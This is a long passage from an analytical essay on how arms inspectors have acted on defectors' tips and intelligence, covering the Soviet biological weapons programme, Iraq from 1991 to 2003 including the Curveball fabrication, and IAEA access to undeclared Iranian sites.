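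Alibek was a better source than Pasechnik in two ways. He had seen Biopreparat from near the top, and he had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. He also had an explanation for the trouble at Koltsovo. He said he had lobbied the health ministry to move the official smallpox stock there from Moscow, mainly as cover for the weapons work. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. He had a book to sell, but Kelly independently rated his information as of considerable value.

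Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the programme had continued. He promised to close it and to dismiss the officials in charge. Further reports from defectors soon suggested that work was continuing at Pasechnik's old institute, and on 22 August Britain and the United States protested again.

### The Trilateral Statement

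The three governments met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 and issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement or Trilateral Agreement. Russia said that it had ended offensive research and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the governments left military sites to working groups, which would consider reciprocal visits. The statement was a political commitment with no inspectorate or voting rule, and it postponed a decision on access to military sites, which mattered most.

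The first test came that November, when a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute with Western observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers thought its inquiry superficial.

American and British teams then visited two Russian sites between 5 and 16 October 1993 and two more between 10 and 21 January 1994, according to Hansard. The procedure gave hosts 24 hours' notice, but they sometimes learned on a Friday about a visit due on Monday. At three of the sites, the teams found signs of past weapons work, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

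The two sides also argued about what counted as a site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the premises. Russia limited the visit to the legal boundary of the named organisation, and would open the neighbouring part only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. A state can cheat under such a rule by placing banned work in a second organisation on the same premises.

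### Russian visitors at Pfizer and Evans Medical

Because Biopreparat posed as a civilian industry, Russia could ask to see Western civilian industry in return. In February 1994 a Russian team visited two Pfizer sites in the United States, at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, and a government animal disease laboratory. In March it visited Evans Medical in Liverpool.

Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it would not admit the Russians until Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The company had 48 hours' notice. At Vigo the visitors saw a derelict plant that the US government had equipped to produce anthrax at the end of the Second World War. Kelly thought the two visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's commercial interests, and he praised the company's professionalism once the Russians were inside. But he wrote that the news sent "shock waves"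 through the American drug industry, and that people there still felt them eight years later.

Evans Medical had an easier time. Russia suspected it of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company prepare, and it showed the Russians that it had never done anything the convention banned. It probably also helped that the accusation was specific, because the company had one question to answer and an innocent explanation.

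Kelly listed hostility from Pfizer, and later from the drug industry's trade association, among the reasons the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001. His claim is plausible but not established, because he was a British official describing an American decision and the American government publicly gave other reasons. If he was right, the four visits, which were meant to keep one investigation going, helped prevent the creation of a permanent inspectorate.

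Some industry scientists were more willing to help. CSIS (2004), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drew on a working group of these scientists, who wrote plans for trial inspections. One member, Will Carpenter, had spent more than 30 years at the chemical company Monsanto and had represented his industry in the trials that preceded the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the scientists were volunteers, and companies that received a foreign team at two days' notice might have felt differently.

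### How the talks ended

After the visits, the three governments tried to agree on rules for future ones. The draft rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives beforehand. At a meeting in London in April 1994, Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their own former programmes. Russia gave its account that October in Moscow, and it fell far short of what the other two governments had expected.

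David Franz, an American colonel and scientist at the Moscow talks, remembered haggling over how many laboratories and inspectors each side could have and what the hosts could cover up. In an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he said the chief American negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel to another room to settle the scientific part of the text, which took them about twenty minutes. Franz later regretted that his side had tried to force an admission instead of working on a common problem. But most of the disputes concerned access to military sites, which two scientists could not have settled.

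The process ended without a formal close. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who never replied. Leitenberg blames Russia for the failure of the talks, while Kelly attributed it to a collective loss of will as other business with Moscow came to seem more likely to succeed. In 2014 Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

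### What private diplomacy gained and lost

The American and British governments could act on Pasechnik's report without putting it before a council, as a state requesting a chemical weapons inspection must. They could therefore decide how much to reveal, and tell only the Soviets. Baker handed Shevardnadze a short paper in the back of a limousine. No rule said how strong the evidence had to be, but in practice it had to convince Bush and Thatcher.

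The first inspectors arrived about eight months after the protest and fifteen months after the defection. That was far slower than a challenge inspection would be, but quicker than the alternatives. Negotiations on a verification protocol failed after six years, and a decade of open accusations over Sverdlovsk had produced only the Soviet claim that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

Avoiding a public accusation let the hosts set the terms. Since nobody had a right of entry, Russia could demand return visits, which shifted attention to Western laboratories, and could exclude its military sites from the agreement. A treaty can settle who may visit which sites before anyone is under suspicion.

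The visits also produced no finding that other governments could use. The teams reported only to Washington and London. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that he could not reveal what Britain had learned, because the agreement allowed only confidential exchanges (Hansard, 1994). By 2002 Western experts were divided over whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

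Russia faced no penalty either. Yeltsin broke his promise to dismiss the officials, and Alibek complained that the colonels who had run the facilities became generals. The pressure may still have reduced the programme. Alibek thought it started the dismantling, and some equipment at Obolensk disappeared. But Kelly pointed out that Russia's economic collapse was also forcing institutes to find civilian work.

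That need for money led to more access than the accusations had. According to Leitenberg, American and European programmes that paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities gave outsiders access to them and assurance that they had moved to civilian work. The military laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

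## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors acting on defectors' reports, true and false

Iraq could not set terms for inspectors as the Soviet Union had, because it had just lost a war. After an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq, in Resolution 687, to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Three insiders strongly influenced what followed: an engineer in 1991, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in 1995 and, from 2000, a man the Americans called Curveball, who had made his story up.

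### Access without a trigger

The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, later described their powers to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war. Inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anybody, check Iraq's statements with its foreign suppliers and receive information from national intelligence services. They could inspect a site without a government's request, a vote on that site or a minimum level of evidence, so a team could drive to a building on one person's word.

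Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, since no country could import its oil while they lasted. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, many inspectors and Council members expected the work to take about a year. Inspectors stayed until 1998 and returned in 2002.

Iraq shows how useful a tip is when inspectors don't need to win a vote, give days of notice or ask permission. Hardly any government would accept such terms in a treaty.

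### An engineer's report, 1991

According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), Iraqi staff at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear centre, helped inspectors find the uranium that Iraq had declared during the first inspections. They readily showed the inspectors where they had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing. But Iraq denied that it had a nuclear weapons programme.

According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, an Iraqi engineer who had defected disclosed that large parts of the nuclear programme had escaped the bombing, including many calutrons ready to start making bomb-grade uranium. Calutrons use magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. The United States had used them in the 1940s and found them slow, so its analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them and looked for centrifuges instead.

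Before the war, the IAEA's directors had refused to work with intelligence agencies. Afterwards, governments gave inspectors overhead pictures and reports from people inside Iraq, which planners combined into a list of sites with a reason for visiting each. Inspectors used what they found at one site to help choose the next. The engineer's report was useful because a picture of heavy equipment on a lorry means little until somebody explains what the equipment does.

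David Kay led the second IAEA team, which arrived in June 1991. Iraqi guards kept it out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, and the equipment was gone by the time it got in. On 28 June, near Fallujah, the inspectors saw trucks driving off with calutron parts. Soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. Iraq soon admitted to an enrichment programme, and according to Blix it enlarged its declaration as the inspections went on.

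The inspectors' right to go anywhere did not get them through the gate, but it let them get close enough to see what was coming out. If Iraq had had the five days that the chemical weapons treaty allows an inspected state, the trucks would probably have left before anyone could photograph them.

The engineer was right about the machines, but their output was harder to determine. *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played with its clandestine nuclear* reports that inspectors put Iraq's highly enriched uranium at 3 kilograms at most. An American estimate leaked to newspapers had put it at about 12 kilograms, on the assumption that the calutrons had started very early and performed better than American laboratories thought they could.

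The discovery also embarrassed the intelligence services. In November 1990 American agencies had estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that the programme had gone much further than any of them had believed, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on Iraq. From then on, analysts expected Iraq to be hiding something.

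### Hussein Kamel, 1995

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on the night of 7 August 1995, according to *Hussein Kamil* (Woods, Palkki and Stout, 2012). By then UNSCOM was already closing in on the biological weapons that Iraq had denied having. Early that year its inspectors had confronted Iraqi officials with records of imported bacterial growth medium, in quantities that Iraq's small civilian biotechnology industry could not have used. The WMD Commission credits both the confrontation and the defection for Iraq's confession.

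Iraq's government acted before Kamel had told the inspectors anything. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported that it dropped a 31 August deadline it had set for Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and invited him to Baghdad. On 20 August, as the inspectors were preparing to leave, officials led them to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. According to the IAEA, the buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents, and tons of metals. Iraq could now claim that Kamel had been hiding the programmes from everyone.

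Iraq handed over the largest set of documents because it feared what Kamel would say. The Soviet government had used the time after Pasechnik's defection to clean up and prepare cover stories. Iraq, however, had inspectors in the country and needed their reports to get sanctions lifted, so it was better off confessing first and blaming Kamel.

Ekeus interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August, along with Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, who led UNSCOM's missile team. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* shows that the inspectors already knew much of what Kamel told them. Ekeus asked whether Iraq had put germ agents in missile warheads. Kamel said very few, and agreed when Ekeus suggested 25. Iraq later declared the same number, but Kamel's answer gives it little support because Ekeus had proposed the figure.

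Kamel added that Iraq's Special Guards were hiding two Scud missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme, and he named two people who might know where. He also sent for a major who had fled with him, who confirmed that Iraq had hidden two missile moulds on his farm until 1992. According to the WMD Commission, Kamel also revealed details of Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX that American intelligence had not known. Iraq then admitted making more VX than it had declared and perfecting a way to store one of its ingredients.

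Kamel was wrong on one important point. Iraq had told the inspectors that after invading Kuwait it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium in its French and Russian reactor fuel. Kamel denied this, but the IAEA concluded that the programme had existed and that war damage had stopped it before Iraq diverted any fuel. Kamel may have been protecting himself, since he had been in charge of the weapons work.

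He also said that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, and that no biological weapons remained. Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no trace of the destruction. They had found none because Iraq had carried out much of it without inviting them, in breach of Resolution 687. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the biological weapons in 1991. Kamel's statement that none remained was the most important true one in the interview, but it had little effect. Inspectors find it harder to confirm that weapons are gone than to check a report of where they are. American analysts paid more attention to what he said about VX, which strengthened their belief that Iraq was concealing a programme.

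In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main germ weapons plant, and Iraq issued a new declaration. Kamel returned to Iraq early that year on a promise of safety, and Saddam's security services killed him, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

### UNSCOM's replacement

UNSCOM's dependence on governments' intelligence eventually ruined its reputation. Its teams flew in through an American base in Bahrain, where they received briefings and reported back afterwards. Some inspectors also worked for national intelligence services. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that when the press exposed this, the scandal discredited the whole organisation. Iraq could point to real cases, whereas North Korea had little evidence when it accused the IAEA of spying for the Americans.

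In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, whose staff had to be UN employees. Blix became its head in March 2000. He wanted governments to name sites for him, but insisted that "the traffic is one way". Even so, he thought UNMOVIC had probably told the suppliers what it found at the sites they named. That seems reasonable, since an intelligence service can't improve its tips if it never learns whether they were right.

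Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until September 2002. Blix thought it then offered access because of the American military build-up. Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003.

### Curveball and his handlers

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, he first told German officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He then changed his story and said that he had led a team equipping trucks to brew germ weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) summarised his claims that Iraq had built seven mobile units at six locations and that three had begun production. He told the Germans that he had visited only one of the locations,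 a group of warehouses at Djerf al-Naddaf, southeast of Baghdad.

UNSCOM's inspectors had suspected that Iraq might make germs in trucks. In 1994, on an Israeli tip, they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" and found only ice cream. The inspectors' earlier suspicion made Curveball's account sound right to American analysts. CIA officials later concluded that he had put it together from facts, internet research and office gossip.

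No intelligence service properly vetted him. The BND refused to let Americans question him, saying that he hated them and spoke no English. It sent its reports to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which distributed almost a hundred reports from him in twenty months. DIA officials told the WMD Commission that their agency was only a "conduit" and that judging the source was up to the analysts. The CIA's analysts checked whether the trucks he described were technically feasible, and American contractors confirmed that the design worked. But the commission noted that analysts can judge only whether a story is consistent and plausible. The officers who handle a source have to establish whether he had the access he claims and why he is talking.

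The warnings began early:

- In May 2000 a CIA doctor took Curveball's blood to see whether a germ accident he had described had exposed him to anything. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English.
- In 2001 the BND said that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. Two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of Djerf al-Naddaf showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
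- In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting true.
- In autumn 2002 a BND officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny having said so.
- In January 2003 the CIA's own station in Germany cabled that nobody had been able to verify his information.

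In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the supporting evidence proved only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst responsible for Iraq's germ weapons disagreed, and the official who had called the meeting sided with her. The commission could not establish how much of this reached the CIA's leaders. George Tenet, the director, and his deputy denied that anyone had told them Curveball might be lying.

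American intelligence agencies had already concluded in October 2002, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons. Their estimate attributed its claim about the trucks to several sources, although Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports and the others one each. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the trucks to the Security Council.

### What inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

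That month UNMOVIC's biological inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf and found a grain-handling facility where, according to the IAEA (2003), a state seed company operated. They inspected it again at the end of the month. The Los Angeles Times concluded that evidence the UN inspectors had gathered before the war disproved Curveball's account.

UNMOVIC had much the same experience with tips in general. The Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* reported that by mid-January inspectors had visited 13 sites that American and British agencies had flagged as major concerns, and had reported no signs of revived weapons work. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Blix told reporters in June that intelligence services had sent UNMOVIC to "a great many sites" and that only three had yielded anything, none of it weapons of mass destruction. An account published by the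 IAEA lists the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. Inspectors carried out about 700 inspections in all, but not all followed tips. The success rate of the tips can't be calculated without the number of sites the services named, but it was clearly low, and most of the sites inspected on their advice must have been innocent.

The documents were in a private home, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report. A satellite could not have seen them there, so the lead quite possibly came from a person.

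The leads given to inspectors yielded little mainly because there was almost nothing to find. The Iraq Survey Group later searched the country under military occupation and found no stockpiles either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, some critics alleged that governments had not shared all their usable intelligence with the inspectors. If so, the intelligence services' best leads might have turned up more.

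Inspectors had more success with weapons that Iraq had partly declared. They found 231 illegal Volga missile engines, of which Iraq had declared importing only 131, and supervised the destruction of 72 banned missiles of another type, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

### Why the findings changed nothing

On 14 February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He said large quantities of banned items were still unaccounted for, but that nobody should jump to the conclusion that they existed. The invasion began on 20 March.

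The accounting gaps looked worse than they were. Inspectors calculated what Iraq should have left by subtracting what it had used and destroyed from what it had made. Blix had assumed that the Iraqis kept good records, but he later accepted that in the rush at the end of the Gulf War they had buried some things without recording it. He said Iraq was then in the awkward position of having to declare weapons that it did not have.

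American analysts had also stopped treating a failed search as evidence against their theory. One CIA memorandum said of the mobile laboratories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". This reasoning is partly sound, because a failed search counts against a claim only if it would probably have found the thing, and trucks can be moved. But the wall and the warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf were fixed, and they contradicted Curveball's account of the only site he claimed to have seen.

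The CIA did not question Curveball, the defector who had described germ factories on trucks, until March 2004. Interviewers showed him satellite pictures of a six-foot wall that would have blocked the trucks at the site he had described, and he could not explain it. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed had happened there, and his supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. The CIA withdrew his reports that May. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of mobile germ factories, and judged that two trailers captured after the invasion were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

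The WMD Commission called the affair a major intelligence failure and attributed it mainly to reliance on Curveball. It found no evidence of political pressure on analysts before the war. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, it also reported that analysts who afterwards urged the CIA to admit its mistake lost their jobs. The inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, but in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector who was there in those months argues that officials in Washington and London ignored plenty of good information from them.

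### Telling the true tips from the false one

All three sources gave plenty of detail, so the amount of detail was a poor guide to their reliability. Technical detail was not much better. Curveball, an engineer, could describe a workable truck-mounted fermenter, but this showed only that Iraq could have built one. Details about places were much more useful because a site visit or satellite image could disprove them. The equipment that the 1991 defector described was found on trucks, whereas the route that Curveball described was blocked by a wall.

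Corroboration helped only when it was independent. In 1991 and 1995 it came from objects and records that the defectors had not supplied, such as the convoy and the records of growth medium imports. Curveball's corroboration came mostly from other Iraqi sources. American intelligence had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, so it reappeared in the October 2002 estimate and in Powell's speech. Another took back his story in October 2003. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had kept assuring them that several sources supported Curveball.

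The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to win asylum, and an operations officer had noticed that he became less helpful once he had it. But people with true stories also want asylum, which is a problem for proposals to offer it to AI whistleblowers. Kamel told *Time* that he had acted in his country's interests, according to Fischer's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, but he also had strong reason to play down his own part. A source's motive is most useful for deciding which statements to check first, and Kamel's denial of the crash programme was an obvious candidate.

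The largest difference between the Kamel and Curveball cases was in the questioning. People who had spent four years studying Kamel's programmes questioned him within about two weeks of his defection. Zifferero showed him a supposed letter to him that the IAEA already believed was a forgery, and Kamel called it false and pointed out mistakes. The Americans relied on Curveball for four years before they could question him closely.

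Inspectors were also good at checking documents. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The CIA took months to examine them. When the IAEA received copies, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. They contained misspelled words, fake signatures and the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was actually a Friday.

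## Iran since 2002: an exile group's disclosure, a stolen archive and access to undeclared sites

In February 2003, while the IAEA was examining the Niger forgeries, its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited a uranium enrichment site in Iran that an exile group had revealed six months earlier. In Iran, unlike in Iraq, inspectors had only the rights that the government had accepted and had to negotiate for anything more. Fifteen years later, the IAEA had to decide what to do with a much larger tip, an archive of documents that Israeli agents had stolen in Tehran.

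### The exiles' disclosure, 2002

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran held a press conference describing nuclear sites that Iran had not revealed to the IAEA. The council is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition group that the United States then listed as terrorist. Press reports after the event mentioned a large underground facility at Natanz and a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors need.

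It is still unclear where the group got its information. It may have had informants in Iran, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), former American officials say the United States already knew of at least some of the activities. Journalists have also reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information, though nobody has proved this publicly. A government might well pass information to exiles to expose a site without revealing how it found it. In that case the disclosure may have rested on satellite images or intercepted calls rather than on an insider.

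The IAEA could check the claim without knowing its source, because a large building site is easy to confirm. In September 2002 ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, whether the reports were true. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Aghazadeh agreed to a visit that year, which the two sides planned for October, but it took place on 21 and 22 February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. It had already installed over 100 centrifuge casings in the pilot plant. The Arms Control Association reported that the project was more advanced than the Agency had realised.

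Iran had not clearly broken its safeguards agreement by building these sites in secret. Under the arrangements then in force, it did not have to send the Agency a new plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and it did not have to declare heavy water plants at all. During the visit it agreed to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

The Agency found the first violations through a supplier state rather than the exiles. That state had recently confirmed, after repeated enquiries, that it had sent uranium to Iran in 1991. Iran admitted that it had received 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds without ever reporting them and had turned some into metal. In June 2003 the Agency concluded that Iran had failed to meet its obligations over this material and the places where it had stored and processed it. The exiles had exposed a secret that was probably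 legal, but their disclosure made it much harder for Iran to put off the Agency's other questions.

### A workshop altered before inspectors took samples

The Agency also asked about the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where, according to open sources, Iran might have enriched uranium. Iran said it had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material, because it had tested its designs by simulation. It refused a visit, arguing that it had to allow such visits and sampling only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet signed. Iran had a good legal case, since a parts workshop is not a nuclear facility, and the Agency was relying on Iran's stated policy of transparency.

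Iran let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then there had been "considerable modification of the premises", according to the IAEA's follow-up report that month, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The Agency warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples.

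The Agency also had its own reasons to doubt Iran's account. Its centrifuge experts judged that nobody could have reached the level of development they saw at Natanz from open sources and simulation alone, without testing machines with uranium gas. Inspectors also found that 1.9 kilograms of the imported gas was missing from two small cylinders, and Iran blamed leaking valves.

Despite the alterations, the August samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared, according to the IAEA. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with imported uranium gas from 1998 to 2002, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reported.

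Iran said that the highly enriched particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, and in 2005 the Agency concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported this for most of them. The particles did not prove that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium, because samples can show that material was present without showing who made it.

In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images showing that Iran had cleared Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. The IAEA used the images to request access and gained it that June. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that inspectors could take no useful samples, and that it would not let them see the rubble.

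### What the Additional Protocol allows

Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's basic safeguards agreement, on 18 December 2003. The IAEA drew up the model text in the 1990s, after the cases of Iraq and North Korea had shown how little inspectors could learn about undeclared sites. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including its nuclear research and centrifuge workshops. It must also allow complementary access, which means short visits to check that its declarations are correct and complete.

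The grounds for a visit depend on the place:

| Place | Ground for access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a declared nuclear site | A selective check for undeclared material or activities, with no suspicion needed | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another inspection there |
| Other declared places, such as centrifuge workshops | A question or inconsistency about the state's declarations | 24 hours |
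| Any other place the Agency names | A question or inconsistency about the state's declarations, with sampling as the purpose | 24 hours |

The Agency must give written notice with its reasons. If it has a question, it must first let the state answer, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. An individual visit does not need a sponsoring government, a vote by the Board of Governors or a set standard of proof, so an insider tip about an undeclared site could lead to one as long as the Agency judged that the tip raised a real question. Unlike the special inspection that North Korea refused, such a visit has a fixed notice period.

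The limits on inspectors matter most at undeclared sites. There they may take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust, but may use other methods, such as radiation detectors, only if the samples leave the question open. They have no right to interview staff, so they can't insist on checking a tip with the insider's colleagues. The state can ask for managed access. If it is "unable" to let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the Agency's requirements at nearby locations or by other means, which gives a reluctant government some room to argue.

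Iran applied the Protocol without ratifying it, and the Agency used it to visit Kalaye again in January 2004, according to the IAEA (2004). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol, resuming in January 2016 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a nuclear deal with six powers.

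### The archive and the four sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of paper files and disks about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed some of it on television that April. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment in a yard at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, as opposed to natural traces in the soil.

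The IAEA has the whole archive, according to Albright and colleagues. It has never published a full account of how it judged the documents, and says only that it subjects all information, about every state, to "an extensive and rigorous corroboration process". But some of its work is visible. It sent its first letter to Iran on 5 July 2019, more than a year after Netanyahu's broadcast. By the end of August it had asked about three places, although Albright and colleagues count roughly fifteen other major sites in the archive. It also compared the claims with other evidence. In May 2020 it sent Iran open-source material and information that Iran had supplied in 2003, and explained the technical basis for its questions. These details appear in the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020).

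The table combines the Agency's descriptions with those of Albright and colleagues.

| Site | Suspected use | Condition of the site | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storing nuclear equipment and material until 2018 | Cleaned up in 2018–19 | 2019: processed uranium |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for converting uranium, until 2003 | Most buildings demolished in 2004 | 2020: processed uranium |
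| Marivan | Test explosions for a bomb design, 2003 | Partly cleared from July 2019 | 2020: processed uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling uranium metal for a part that starts a bomb's chain reaction | Levelled in 2003 and 2004 | None, since nothing useful remained |

The work at Marivan began in early July 2019, weeks before the Agency first wrote to Iran about the site on 21 August. One possible reason is that Iran knew what Israel had stolen and could guess where inspectors would want to go. Soviet officials had been in the same position after Pasechnik defected. Relying on a stolen archive does not expose an informant to punishment by a security service, but the archive's owner can read any remaining copies and prepare for inspections.

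### Iran's refusal

Iran did not answer the Agency's letters or three reminders. On 26 and 27 January 2020 the Agency notified Iran that it wanted to take samples at Varamin and Marivan on 28 and 30 January, according to the IAEA's March 2020 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran said on 27 January that it could not provide access. It later objected to the word "denial" and said it was only waiting for legal clarifications.

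In a note to other governments, *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020), Iran's Permanent Mission argued that the Protocol requires the Agency to give reasons for access, and that copies of papers that were neither authentic nor public did not count. But the Protocol requires the Agency to state its question, which it did, and does not require proof.

Iran also argued that Israel, which is outside the NPT, could not use the safeguards system against a member, because treaties create no rights for states that have not joined them. This misdescribes the request, because the right to take samples belonged to the Agency, whoever had supplied the information. Iran correctly pointed out that the Agency's glossary does not count secret intelligence as open-source information, but the Protocol does not limit the Agency to open sources.

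Iran's objection that the matter was closed was stronger. In December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, the Board had ended its consideration of Iran's past weapons work. Iran said that the Agency was reopening the matter under a different pretext and would then have to go through "thousands of pages of fabricated allegations". The Agency answered that its requests came from the safeguards agreement and the Protocol and were unrelated to the deal. The Agency seems right. The Board's decision dealt with what it knew in 2015, but Iran still had a duty to declare its nuclear material, and the Agency needed to know where any undeclared uranium was now.

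Iran's last argument was that if stolen papers could gain inspectors access to one site, any hostile government could use forged ones to gain access to others. The spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, said that Iran sought to prevent such a precedent. The concern is reasonable, as Curveball had shown how much damage a false source can do, but the Protocol already limits what a forger could gain. The Agency was asking to swab two places that Iran described as ordinary industrial or mining sites. If the documents were false, clean samples would have embarrassed Israel without revealing much that Iran wanted kept secret.

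On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully and give prompt access. Russia and China voted against, according to Radio Farda's *Spokesman Says IAEA Resolution On Full Inspections Sets 'No Obligation' For Iran* (2020), whereas the Board had adopted its 1993 demand to North Korea without a vote. In July the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that things "will be bad" if inspectors had not got in by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA threatens action against Iran this month*.

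Iran relented in August and let inspectors take samples at Marivan, and they visited Varamin the same year. Access had taken about seven months instead of the Protocol's 24 hours. The delay did little harm to the samples, since the suspected work was seventeen years old and traces of uranium last. But it gave Iran time to continue clearing Marivan. Albright and colleagues report that inspectors could not enter a control bunker there during the August visit, and that Iran later demolished it.

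### What the particles proved

Inspectors found processed uranium at both places, as they had at Turquzabad, according to the IAEA (2025). This is strong evidence that the documents were not simply invented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sampling finds processed uranium half the time at a site that really held some, because of cleaning, and one time in fifty at a site that a forger picked at random. If the two results are independent, finding it at both sites is

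(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.02) = 625

times likelier if the documents were genuine than if they were forged.

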